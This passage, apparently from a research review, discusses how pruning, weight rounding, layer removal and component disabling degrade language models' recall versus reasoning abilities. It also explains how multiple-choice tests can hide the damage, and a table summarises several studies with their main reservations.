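Multiple-choice tests add to this bias when researchers use them for knowledge but not for reasoning, because a damaged model can often still pick the right option when it can no longer produce the answer unaided. Researchers can avoid this problem by requiring free-form answers on both kinds of test, as Merullo and colleagues did with PopQA and GSM8K.

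The table lists which ability suffered first or most under each kind of damage.

| Damage | Source | What failed first or most | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting low-curvature directions | Merullo and colleagues | Arithmetic, then recall; several logic tasks held | The edit targets whatever few inputs use |
| Pruning scattered weights | Jin and colleagues | Recall, before use of information in the prompt | No test of multi-step inference |
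| Pruning scattered weights | Zhang and colleagues | Multi-fact recall, then competition maths, then logic | One usable model and few questions |
| Rounding weights to 3 bits | Zhang and colleagues | Multi-fact recall, before competition maths | Recall score was low from the start |
| Removing one layer | Nepal and colleagues | Mathematics; recall had no critical layer | Mathematics includes calculation |
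| Removing a quarter of the layers | Shrestha and colleagues | Written maths, before multiple-choice knowledge | The formats differ |
| Disabling selected components | Fartale and colleagues | Whichever ability the components were selected for | 30 prompts per ability, no undamaged scores |
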